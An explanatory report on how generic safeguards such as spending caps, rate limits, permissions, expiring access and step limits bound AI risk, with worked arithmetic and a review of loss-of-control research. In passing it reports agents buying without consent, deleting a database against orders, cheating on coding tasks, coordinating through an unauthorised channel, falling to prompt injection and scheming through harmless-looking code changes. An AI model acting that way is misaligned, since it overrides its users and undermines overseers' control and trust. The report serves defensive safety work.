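# Which components of risk generic AI safeguards actually bound

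## The five components of risk and what it means to bound one

Generic safeguards, also called hazard-agnostic safeguards, are limits that people place on an artificial intelligence (AI) system without first listing the ways it could cause harm. Examples include a spending cap, a short list of approved users and an off switch. Many familiar safeguards, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making explosives, instead address one particular danger that somebody identified beforehand.

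General-purpose models are the reason to want limits that don't depend on foreseeing each danger. Developers train such a model once, and customers then use it in medicine, finance or programming, sometimes in ways the developers never considered. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, call large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, "multi-hazard systems" because each application brings its own errors and misuses. If nobody can list every danger in advance, a limit that works without the list is useful, though how useful depends on which part of the risk it limits.

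### Five components, one purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, to buy its laboratory supplies. The agent can act in the outside world only by placing orders and sending email.

The model could read "10 boxes of 100" as "100 boxes of 100". A fraudster could send an invoice with instructions to the agent hidden in the small print. An employee could use the agent to buy himself a laptop. Each of these is a hazard, a source of possible harm. The harm is the damage itself, which in all three cases is the money missing from the company's account.

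*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) adds two distinctions that help sort such cases. The first is between harm that definitely occurred and harm that could have occurred, which includes near-misses, where harm was imminent. If a clerk spots the hundred boxes and cancels the order before payment, the company has had a near-miss. The second is between tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and often price, and intangible harm, such as distress or lost trust. A spending cap has an obvious meaning for tangible harm, but it is much harder to say what a cap on lost trust would be.

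Risk has five components. One is likelihood, the probability of a harmful event over a stated period or number of uses. The period matters a good deal. An agent that gets one order in 10,000 badly wrong is very unlikely to do so on any single order, but if it handles 200 orders a day for 250 working days a year and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad order in the year is above 99%.

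Severity is how bad one event is for those it affects. For the purchasing agent, it could range from a surplus box of gloves to a month's budget spent on reagents that expire in a week. The exposed population is everyone the harm could reach, whether or not they use the system. It includes the agent's suppliers, everyone in its address book, and other customers of a supplier whose stock the agent has emptied. This component can outweigh the others. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which pick videos or products for people online. The harm to each person may be slight, but the systems influence practically everyone on the platform.

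Duration is the time from the start of the harm to its end. The harm from a mistaken one-off order ends when the goods are returned, while a mistaken standing order repeats every week until somebody notices it in the accounts. Reversibility is how much of the harm people can undo afterwards, and how much money or effort that takes. A harm's duration does not determine its reversibility. A supplier can refund a year of overpayments, but samples ruined because a missed delivery left a freezer without coolant for one night cannot be recovered.

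### Other ways to divide risk

Official definitions mostly use two components. *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It is part of the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NIST is revising. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same pair, probability and severity.

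Likelihood and severity are convenient for deciding whether to accept a risk, because they can be multiplied into one figure, but they are less useful for working out what a safeguard does. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing €100,000 and a certain yearly loss of €1,000 both average €1,000 a year. Capping any loss at €5,000 reduces the first average to €50 and leaves the second unchanged.

Disaster researchers split risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. With a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the people and buildings it would reach, and vulnerability is how defenceless they are. The split is useful because each part calls for a different remedy. Nobody can stop an eruption, but a council can refuse building permits near the crater and plan shelters and evacuation routes. Zanotti and colleagues apply this scheme to AI. With technology, unlike volcanoes, people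 can sometimes remove the hazard entirely, as several countries did when they banned asbestos.

The first term, hazard, is the difficult one for generic safeguards. Zanotti and colleagues concede that "we cannot intervene to reduce unspecified hazards" and propose limiting uses and users instead, such as by keeping language models out of medical diagnosis and releasing a new system to few people at first. The restriction on diagnosis is only partly generic, because someone has to suspect medicine in particular, while starting with few users requires no such suspicion. The five-component split keeps exposure but removes hazard from the list of components, because the hazard may stay unspecified. It divides vulnerability between severity, which includes susceptibility to damage, and reversibility, which includes the ability to recover.

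Human rights law has a scheme closer to the five components. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". According to *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to those principles, scale is the gravity of the impact, scope is the number of people affected, and irremediability is any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Compensation counts only as far as it can do that. A refund fully reverses an overcharge, for example, but no payment reverses the exposure of an employee's medical order to a list of strangers. Under the guide, severity also takes priority over probability when human rights are at stake. This is a value judgement, but it also suits a situation where nobody knows the probability.

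The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, has the longest list. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives six characteristics that contribute to a risk being "systemic", which roughly means large enough to spread across the European market. The risk grows with the model's capabilities; it grows with the model's reach; it materialises rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations"; it sets off other risks; it is difficult or impossible to reverse; or a few actors can cause disproportionate damage.

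Velocity in the Code means the speed of onset, not how long the harm lasts. Duration has no entry of its own. Persistence appears under reversal, where the Code refers to lasting changes that are permanent or take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". The six characteristics serve to identify which risks are systemic. When signatories later estimate a risk, they return to probability and severity, for example as a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

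Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists likelihood, scale, affected populations and duration as factors, along with causality, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation. The list covers four of the five components under slightly different names but has no separate entry for reversibility.

### A fuse and a warning label

A household fuse and the warning label on a hairdryer both make a home safer. The label warns against using the hairdryer near the bath. Some people comply, so accidents become rarer, but nothing stops a person who ignores the label, and it covers only the danger its writer had in mind. The fuse is a thin wire that melts when the current through it stays above a rated value, whether the cause is a frayed cable, a flooded socket or something else.

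The label provides a reduction, which lowers an average or an estimate, while the fuse provides a bound, a ceiling that holds for every hazard that meets stated conditions. For the fuse, this means that an electrician has fitted the right one, nobody has bridged it with foil, and the fault draws its current through that circuit. The ceiling also limits current, not injuries. A current far below a household fuse's rating can kill, so a working fuse protects the wiring from fire but leaves the person in the bath in danger.

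The same applies to the purchasing agent. A line in its instructions telling it to buy only what the laboratory needs is a label. A payment card with a bank-enforced limit of €2,000 a day is a fuse, because the company can lose no more than that through the card each day, whatever the hazard. But the agent can also email a supplier and ask for goods on credit, and the card's limit doesn't cap that loss. Limiting one channel bounds the harm only if the harm has to pass through that channel.

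A bound is not always the better safeguard. A filter that catches 99 out of 100 wrong orders cuts the number of losses a hundredfold, though an order it misses can cause a loss of any size. The card limit caps each day's loss at €2,000 but doesn't reduce the number of wrong orders, so the company could still lose that much every day. That possible loss is the residual risk, the risk left after the safeguards have worked as designed.

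Regulators sometimes use "bound" more loosely. IMDA, the Singaporean government body that wrote the country's framework for AI agents, advises organisations to "assess and bound the risks upfront", and ties those risks to the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and to its autonomy. "Bound" here means something like restricting an agent's reach at the design stage, which may not produce a numerical upper limit on risk.

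### Why an unnamed hazard has no likelihood

Engineers usually estimate a likelihood by defining an event, counting how often it happened and dividing by the number of opportunities. Three wrong quantities in 30,000 orders, for example, give a likelihood of one in 10,000. Engineers cannot do this for a hazard nobody has thought of, because they have not defined an event to count. According to NIST, being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

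A company could tally every loss its agent caused without studying the causes, as a fire insurer can work from the number of houses that burned. This works where the record is long and the future resembles the past. Zanotti and colleagues give reasons to doubt both conditions for general-purpose AI. Operating experience is thin, and people keep finding new uses, so a retrospective study covers only earlier ones. Some risks may appear only once a very large number of people use a system, and even a carefully run small trial would miss them.

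A ceiling on effects holds whatever the cause, because it limits the channel through which the effects occur. For example, a bank will refuse a payment above an agent's spending limit regardless of why the agent is overspending. Likelihood generally has no comparable ceiling, except the useless one that no probability exceeds 100%.

Restricting what an agent can do is a partial exception. If the agent has no means of sending money abroad, the likelihood that it does so is zero for as long as the restriction holds, whatever the hazard. This bounds the likelihood of one kind of act, but it moves the uncertainty to the chance that the restriction fails. That chance is also hard to estimate, because the restriction may fail in a way that nobody has thought of.

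### The safeguards

A capability limit restricts what a model can do, wherever operators deploy it and whatever they connect it to. For example, a developer might leave certain material out of the training data, or a company might choose a small model that can do little besides match catalogue numbers.

Permissions concern the model's surroundings. An affordance is a resource or opportunity through which a system can affect the world, such as a tool or a network connection, and a permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. For example, the purchasing agent has an email account as an affordance and permission to use it only to write to existing suppliers. The main attraction of working on permissions is that operators can list them even when nobody knows the full extent of an agent's capabilities.

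Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the permissions its current task needs. An agent that compares prices in the morning and places orders in the afternoon doesn't need permission to order until the afternoon. The aim is to limit the blast radius, which is everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to grant new authorisation.

An access restriction limits who may use a model or some of its functions. The EU Code gives the example of opening a model to vetted users first and widening access as monitoring data come in. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but people who never use it can still be harmed, so the number of users is a poor guide to the size of the exposed population.

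A rate limit caps actions, spending or output per unit of time, like the €2,000 a day on the card. It limits how fast damage can build up but not for how long, so people combine it with other limits to cap total loss. It also needs to specify whether it applies to each agent or to the whole fleet, meaning many agents working for one owner or running on one underlying model. If 500 agents each have a limit of €2,000 a day, the fleet can spend €1 million a day without any agent exceeding its limit.

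A circuit breaker automatically halts activity once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. For example, the company could freeze all purchasing when the day's orders reach three times the usual number. Unlike a rate limit, which lets activity continue at the permitted pace, a tripped breaker stops it until a person or timer restarts it. Someone has to choose which quantity to measure, and the breaker won't respond to harm that doesn't change that quantity.

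Shutdown means stopping a running system or withdrawing a deployed model. It affects duration by ending the system's own activity, but the supplier still delivers orders already placed.

Rollback returns a system or its data to an earlier state, for instance by restoring last night's copy of the supplier database. It affects reversibility, but only for systems and data the operator controls. The company can restore its own records, but it can't undo changes in the supplier's warehouse or other people's inboxes.

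### Safety cases and the list of hazards

Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries commonly justify a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

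In the sample objective from Buhl and colleagues, the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. A system a few years old has too short an operating record to confirm such a figure, so the developer has to break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. In their sketch for a current model, these claims concern dangerous capabilities. Experts set a red line for each capability, tests show that the model stays below every line, and the developer concludes that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

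This is why safety cases normally begin with a list of hazards. Claims about individual hazards establish overall safety only if the list is complete. Proving that a model cannot help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or fraud would not rule out a fourth route to disaster that is missing from the list. Under the EU Code, signatories likewise compile a list of risks from broad headings such as public health, public security and fundamental rights, add a set that the Code specifies, including loss of control and cyber offence, and then analyse each one. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and for a safety margin when signatories decide whether the risks are acceptable. These measures help, but they cannot show that the list is complete.

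For a machine with one purpose, engineers can come close to a complete list of risk scenarios, because they know what it will interact with. Buhl and colleagues consider it "virtually impossible" to assess every scenario individually for AI systems that so many people use for such open-ended purposes. They suggest either writing a safety case for one application at a time, or keeping the scope broad and hoping that risk assessment methods improve enough to allow it. They acknowledge critics who think safety cases create false assurance, and report little empirical evidence either way on whether the method works, although most practitioners believe in it.

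A generic safeguard could in principle fill part of the gap. The developer would write a single claim in place of the missing entries, stating that the loss stays under a given figure whatever else goes wrong. Buhl and colleagues allow for this kind of reasoning in their control argument, in which measures around the system prevent serious harm even from a capable model. How well such a claim supports a safety case depends on the evidence behind it.

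Proofs, experiments and records give different kinds of support. A proof holds under its assumptions. For example, the card limit implies by arithmetic that the purchasing agent can spend at most €10,000 in five days, provided that every purchase goes through the card. An experiment covers only the cases tried. If experimenters sent the agent a thousand fraudulent invoices and none got it past the limit, a fraudster could still try something they hadn't tested. NIST also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

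A record covers only past events that somebody noticed and classed as harm. Hoffmann and Frase compare two public databases of AI incidents. Both show a steep rise in recent years, but their totals differ substantially, probably because the compilers define harm and collect cases differently. The purchasing agent's record would also be incomplete. The company's accounts would show its overspending, but there might be no record of a supplier who stopped offering discounts after a rude email.

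## How separate limits combine into a cap on total loss

The purchasing agent's ceiling of €10,000 came from multiplying two limits, €2,000 a day and five days. An operator can multiply more limits in the same way, including limits on different things, such as payment size and the number of agents running. The product caps the total loss whatever goes wrong, provided a few assumptions hold.

### Four limits multiplied

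Suppose an online retailer lets AI agents pay refunds to customers. The payment system rejects any refund above $500, so one action can lose at most $500. It accepts no more than 20 refunds an hour from each agent, which caps the loss at $10,000 an hour per agent. Each agent's access to the payment system expires after 6 hours, and staff check its refunds before they renew it. If that check catches a misbehaving agent, the agent can lose at most $60,000. The retailer runs 10 agents, so it can lose at most $600,000 before everything stops. In general:

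total loss ≤ loss per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped × number of agents

Total loss is the sum of the losses from individual actions. There can be at most 1,200 actions (20 × 6 × 10), and each can lose at most $500.

| Factor | Refund agents | Safeguard that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per action | $500 | Permission with a maximum amount |
| Actions per hour | 20 | Rate limit |
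| Hours until stopped | 6 | Expiring access, circuit breaker or shutdown |
| Number of agents | 10 | Cap on agents running at once |

The $600,000 ceiling is the same whether the agents get one refund in ten wrong or one in a million, so the retailer can calculate it without knowing the error rate. Because the calculation leaves out likelihood, the ceiling limits the loss from one episode but not the number of episodes.

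The system must enforce each limit exactly as the inequality defines it. If the rate limit resets on the hour, an episode from 9:50 to 15:50 touches seven clock hours, so each agent can pay 140 refunds instead of 120 and the ceiling rises to $700,000. The cap on agents has a similar weakness if a new agent starts with a fresh allowance, because ten agents could use up their 20 refunds each in a few minutes and hand over to ten others.

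The number of hours is usually the least certain factor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a developer might supervise an AI coding agent, and identifies a late stop command as one possible failure. The warning may reach staff late, or staff may see the problem at once but wait for approval to act. If 6 hours is only how long staff usually take, the $600,000 is an estimate. Expiring access sets a firmer limit because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, although somebody still has to refuse the renewal. The controls in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) include time limits of this kind for agents whose supervising agent has disappeared, a shutdown signal that each agent passes on to its sub-agents, and caps on how many sub-agents run at once.

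Total loss is capped only if all four limits are in place. Without the $500 maximum, a single refund could empty the account. Without the rate limit, the agents could pay thousands of refunds a minute. If nothing stopped them, they could keep losing $100,000 an hour, or $2.4 million a day. Without a cap on the number of agents, one agent could start copies of itself, each with its own allowance.

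A cap on the total is an alternative to multiplying. If the agents pay from an account that holds $50,000 and has no overdraft, they can lose at most $50,000 from it even if all four limits fail. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends a total cap for customer-service agents because many small actions can add up to a loss that no single action could cause. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the system deducts each action from a running budget before the action takes place, and a sub-agent never receives more than its parent has left. That guarantee covers only one chain of delegation. If a parent with $3,000 left passes the same $3,000 to two sub-agents, they can spend $6,000 between them unless both draw on one running total.

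When a budget can refill, its worst case must include the refills. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates worst cases for attempts instead of dollars. In its system, each step of a job has a maximum number of attempts, and a failed step can send work back to an earlier one, which restores the attempts already used. Three steps with 4 attempts each, in a job that allows 2 such repairs, make at most 36 attempts: 12 for the first pass and 12 after each repair. This calculation works only if the whole job has a single limit on repairs. If each step has its own, two steps can send work back to each other forever without either reaching its limit.

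### Why a 75% recovery rate does not give a lower ceiling

Banks estimate loan losses by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan they won't get back, and the amount outstanding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts this to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its blast radius. Because likelihood is one of the factors, the result is an expected harm, an average over many possible outcomes.

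As with the purchasing agent's orders, the probability of at least one harmful step grows with the number of steps an agent takes before someone reviews its work. If each of T steps has a chance h of being harmful, that probability is 1 − (1 − h)^T. According to the paper, h is hard to estimate, partly because attackers work to make past estimates wrong.

The formula reduces severity by the expected share of the harm that people can undo, which is the chance of noticing in time multiplied by the chance of a remedy once someone notices. If the retailer notices 90% of wrong refunds in time and gets back five in six of those, it recovers 75% on average. It could still lose more than a quarter of $600,000, or $150,000, because 75% is only an average.

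Suppose, though, that the 75% comes from four past incidents. In three, the retailer lost $200 and got all of it back. In the fourth, fraudsters moved the money abroad and the retailer recovered nothing. The average recovery rate is 75%, but the next incident could be like the fourth and cost the full $600,000. A large loss may even be harder to recover than a typical one, since people who set out to steal a lot also plan how to keep it.

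The retailer could cap its total loss at $150,000 by paying a quarter of each refund at once and holding the rest until the returned goods arrive. Each action would then lose at most $125, so 1,200 actions would lose at most $150,000. This is a real ceiling because the rule protects three quarters of every refund, including the worst ones.

### Four assumptions

**People can count the harm in one unit.** Dollars measure refunds well, but they poorly measure a customer's humiliation when an agent wrongly accuses her of fraud, so the retailer can set a separate ceiling for each kind of harm. If the limit of 20 actions an hour also covers messages, the agents can send at most 1,200 insulting messages before they stop, but the limit doesn't cap how much each message hurts.

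The cap on total loss assumes that all the actions together do no more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. When damage overlaps, the cap is too high but still valid. For example, leaking the same address twice is usually not twice as bad as leaking it once.

The limits no longer cap total loss when damage compounds. Suppose the retailer has $1.3 million in its account, and its bank can demand immediate repayment of a $5 million loan if the balance falls below $1 million. The agents pay $400,000 in wrong refunds, the bank calls in the loan, and the retailer goes bankrupt, even though no refund exceeded $500 and the total stayed under $600,000. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls such actions "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

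A similar problem arises in software. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) draft a safety case for a fictional robot maker that uses an AI coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They assume that the agent could spread a flaw over several code changes that each look harmless to a reviewer. They propose analysing all of the agent's contributions together, but say that no standard precedent exists for such a control.

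**The limits must cover every channel.** The refund agents can also read customer records and send email. One of them could be tricked by a fraudster, or pick the wrong attachment, and email out a file with the names and addresses of 200,000 customers. The payment system would record no loss because no money moved. The email would count as one action, well within the hourly limit, and stopping the agent later wouldn't bring the file back. The ceiling on refunds would still hold, but it wouldn't limit the harm to those customers.

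The retailer can fix this by also limiting the email channel. If the system lets an agent open only one customer's record per action, the agents can leak at most 1,200 records in an episode. The retailer can also place a limit at a point that many routes share. A Fortune (2026) article on payments by AI agents recommends checking the user's rules where the money moves. The shop would compare each purchase with a signed record of what the user approved, so a ban on buying would hold even if the agent's software had wider access to the account.

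**Something other than the model enforces the limits.** Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, mention two agents that overstepped their instructions. A user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it bought one without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before purchases. Another agent deleted an entire database after its user told it to change nothing. In both cases the limit was an instruction that the model was supposed to follow.

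A Google demonstration takes the opposite approach, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*. It assumes that an attacker may have taken over the refund agent, and places the safeguards that verify the agent's actions outside the model. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed rules of this kind with defences that use a model's own reasoning. Both may be worth having, but only the fixed rules can support the cap on total loss, because a model's judgement may be wrong.

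A declared limit may also go unenforced. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own work, they found six such limits, including one that their proofs assumed. Testing a limit by trying to exceed it is therefore as important as calculating what it implies.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues argue for similar limits against a much larger danger, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They consider it impractical for now to identify the capabilities that make this possible and watch for them, because researchers disagree on three points.

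Sources disagree about which capabilities matter. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, mentions persuasion and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think), while the EU's Code of Practice does not. It is also unsettled what each capability consists of. Both documents treat autonomous replication as relevant, for instance, but researchers dispute whether a system must be able to copy itself for the danger to arise. Nobody has established at what level a capability becomes dangerous, alone or in combination with others.

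Stix and colleagues therefore want to act on things around the model that people can see and change, namely its affordances, permissions and deployment context (what people use the system for and where). A system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps choose targets are both used in a military setting, but they call only the second a high-stakes deployment. They would reject some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. For other uses, they would apply least privilege to affordances as well as permissions.

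These map fairly well onto the inequality. The context largely determines how much one action can destroy, the affordances determine which channels exist, and the permissions let an operator limit each channel. However, Stix and colleagues don't set any numbers. They expect restrictions to make harm less likely, less severe and less persistent, but this doesn't cap the total loss until somebody enforces a definite limit.

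Stix and colleagues compare scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Their severity axis measures how many people an event affects and how badly, so it combines the inequality's severity and exposed population. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the system and whatever it has set in motion. The inequality's hours until stopped cover only the system. In the example of the leaked file, the agent stops within 6 hours, but the file may circulate for years. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to halting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones up again, so their scheme leaves out reversibility.

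Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control (LoC), of which 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Eight of the 12 fall into a middle category, "Bounded LoC", where "bounded" means that people could eventually contain the event, perhaps at enormous cost, not that anyone has set a ceiling on losses. The other four end in human extinction. The paper uses economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and acknowledges that this may be imperfect. Every scenario therefore scores equally on both, so the paper's graph can't show an event that is severe but brief.

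They also doubt that their approach will work indefinitely. Restrictions make a system less useful, and as systems improve, companies and governments will have stronger reasons to loosen them. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant more permissions or find ways around the restrictions. A ceiling on loss that holds today may therefore be raised or bypassed later.

### Choosing permissions from a model's mistakes

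Least privilege doesn't determine which permissions to cut first. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, propose using a model's wrong answers on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to choose them. The operator tests the model on questions that resemble its future work, identifies the affordances and permissions it would need to carry out each wrong answer, and removes those that the right answer doesn't require.

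In one example, an analyst with secret clearance asks an intelligence agency's AI assistant to summarise 11 pages of notes from a top secret briefing, but some lines have no classification marking. The three wrong answers are to mark all of those lines as top secret, mark them all as unclassified, or include them in the summary unmarked. The right answer is to suggest markings for a person to confirm and leave those lines out of the summary.

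Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions and remove two: editing the notes to add markings, and writing summaries from unmarked lines. Removing them blocks all three wrong answers and leaves the right one available. As with the leaked customer file, a spending cap would not stop a secret from reaching the wrong analyst. Removing the permission to summarise unmarked lines does stop it, if the system enforces the removal and can tell which lines are unmarked.

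The method reintroduces some hazard analysis, because somebody has to think of the wrong answers. The test shows which of the listed mistakes the model tends to make, but it can't reveal a mistake missing from the options. If nobody wrote an option in which the assistant saves the notes to the wrong network, the results give no reason to look at its permission to save files. Once in place, though, the restriction is generic, because it stops the assistant from summarising unmarked lines whether the cause is an error, a trick by an outsider or something nobody has imagined.

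Pistillo and colleagues work through this one invented question and don't report results from any model. They assume that enforcement is effective and acknowledge the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, including unrealistic questions, gaps in coverage and models that behave differently when they detect a test.

### The safety engineers' objection

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety management "always begins" with the system, its context and its hazards. Engineers first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the likelihood or severity of those that remain, and finally decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. The paper criticises how AI researchers write safety cases, but the point also applies to generic safeguards. A limit chosen without analysing hazards may be in the wrong place. The retailer capped refunds because they were easy to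 cap, but the worst harm could happen through email.

Barrett and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a Google DeepMind safety argument. The argument claimed that a model could not do severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals, unless it had both stealth and an understanding of its own situation. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that it did not first list the routes to harm and show that each one required both abilities. They suggested that some harm might not require stealth.

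Hazard analysis can also show where a limit belongs. Carlucci and colleagues list states that the developer must avoid and turn each into a requirement. One such state is having a model too capable for its safeguards. The corresponding requirement is that safeguards always match the model's actual capabilities. If they don't, a second requirement is that the developer strengthen them or restrict the model. Choosing a rate limit in isolation would not lead anyone to ask whether it still suited a newer, more capable model.

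The reply is that a safety case's list of hazards may be incomplete, and a generic limit also covers hazards missing from the list. Carlucci and colleagues call their results a set of candidates drawn from public documents, and say other analysts would probably produce a different set. Barrett and colleagues include generic limits in their safety case, alongside a breakdown of the routes to harm. Physical limits on the robot's output are supposed to protect people from faulty code "whether the defect arose from scheming or mistakes". The safety case is still a draft, and nobody has gathered the evidence for it.

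The objection is right about where limits belong, but it doesn't show that an operator must list every cause of harm before setting one. To apply the inequality, the retailer needs to know what it could lose and through which channels. That list is shorter than a list of causes, and for an agent with two or three affordances it may be nearly complete. This reply is weaker for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because its only channel is conversation and a limit on the number of messages doesn't cap what a reader might do after a single answer.

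## Mathematical results on likelihood and irreversible harm

If a retailer could survive one $600,000 loss from its refund agents but not five, it also needs a limit on how often such losses occur. For irreversible harm, such as a leaked customer file, even one event may be too many.

### How many steps an agent may take

Limiting the number of steps an agent takes should make harmful events rarer. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates how high the limit can be. In the model, a run ends when the agent completes its task, stops safely (by reporting that the task is impossible or handing it to a person), or escapes, meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside the set its operator approved. Otherwise the agent takes another step, even if the system has just blocked an attempt to go outside the approved set.

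Each ending has some probability of happening at the next step, given that the run is still going. Statisticians call this a hazard rate, which is a different thing from a hazard in the sense of a source of harm. Suppose that at each step a refund agent has a 4% chance of completing its task, a 0.9% chance of handing it to staff, and a 0.1% chance of escaping, for instance by opening the records of a customer who has nothing to do with the case. The run then has a 5% chance of ending at each step. To escape at step 3, the agent has to get through two steps without the run ending, so the probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1%. Adding up these probabilities for every step from 1 to K gives:

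chance of escape within K steps = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Here e is the escape rate per step and h is the chance per step that the run ends in any way. Without a step limit, the chance of escape approaches e ÷ h, which for this agent is 0.1 ÷ 5, or 2%.

The retailer can turn the formula round. It picks a tolerance, ε, for the chance of an escape in one run, and solves for K:

largest K = ln(1 − ε × h ÷ e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

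With a tolerance of 1%, the fraction is ln(0.5)/ln(0.95), or −0.693/−0.0513, which equals 13.5, so the agent may take 13 steps. The first formula gives a 0.97% chance of escape for 13 steps and 1.02% for 14. If the retailer tolerated 2% or more, it would need no step limit.

If the task is impossible, the 4% chance of completion drops to zero and the chance of escape in an unlimited run rises from 2% to 10%. If the agent also never gives up, it is certain to escape eventually. Having a way to stop therefore matters as well as having a step limit. On one set of coding tasks with contradictory requirements, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person. Bouke considers this consistent with more frequent safe stopping, but the published totals aren't enough to tell whether the model also tried fewer shortcuts.

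### A step limit without a known escape rate

The limit of 13 steps depends on an escape rate of 0.1%. If the retailer has that figure wrong, the same limit allows a very different chance of escape:

| Actual escape rate per step | Chance of escape within 13 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 59% |

A step limit bounds the likelihood of an escape only if the operator knows an upper limit on the escape rate per step. The chance of an escape is at most the number of steps multiplied by that upper limit, so 10 steps at no more than 0.1% each keep it to 1% or less. The operator doesn't need to know how often the agent completes or abandons its tasks.

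Getting even that one figure takes a lot of observation. If the true rate were 0.1%, the retailer would still have about a 5% chance of watching 3,000 steps without seeing an escape. Seeing none in that many steps is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but only for steps like the ones the retailer watched. The rate may differ greatly between tasks. Bouke uses OpenAI's figures on agents that coordinated through an unauthorised message board to calculate that tasks no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up there as tasks some model had solved. This figure compares tasks rather than steps, but it makes a constant rate across all tasks hard to believe.

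The limit may also change the rate. An agent that knows it has three steps left might take risks that it wouldn't take with a hundred, so a tighter limit could make harm more likely. Bouke warns that the formula doesn't carry over from one step limit to another if the agent's behaviour depends on the limit. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, 90 don't state whether the agent knew its limit, and none releases all the data that the full model needs. A second reader agreed only moderately with the first on many details of the audit, but the finding about missing data held even when every doubtful answer was resolved in the evaluations' favour.

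Permissions directly affect the escape rate, which is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its approved set multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. An agent that tries to open a stranger's records at one step in 100, and succeeds one time in ten, has an escape rate of 0.1%. If the database refuses every such request, the escape rate through that channel is zero even if the agent keeps trying. However, only 23 of the 102 evaluations even partly distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, so the evaluations' results seldom show whether a low rate is due to the agent making few attempts or to its attempts being blocked.

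The model also measures escapes rather than harm. If a refund agent pays a fraudster $500 within its permissions, it has completed an approved action, and the run would count as a success in the model. The 1% applies to a single run, and over 200 independent runs of up to 13 steps each, the chance of at least one escape is about 86%.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

An operator who can't determine a single rate could instead keep every plausible estimate and act on the worst one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gives a bound on the probability of harm. The proof assumes that one of several theories of how the world works is correct, but the operator doesn't know which. The highest estimate of harm among these theories is at least as high as the correct theory's estimate, so an operator who rejects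 any action for which the highest estimate is too high can't underestimate the danger.

In practice some theories deserve more weight than others. Bayesian statistics gives each theory a starting weight, then raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicts the data. Suppose a retailer's safety system has four theories about what happens if an agent emails a certain file to a supplier:

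| Theory | Weight after the data so far | Chance that the email causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 0.9% | 30% |
| D | 0.1% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 0.63%. The rule from Bengio and colleagues instead ranks the theories by weight and drops any whose weight is too small a share of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. With a cut-off of 0.4%, the rule keeps theory C, because 0.9 is about 0.9% of 99.9, and drops theory D. The system then uses the highest chance of harm among the remaining theories, which is 30%. If the retailer forbids actions with more than a 1% chance of harm, the cautious rule would stop the email, which the average would let through.

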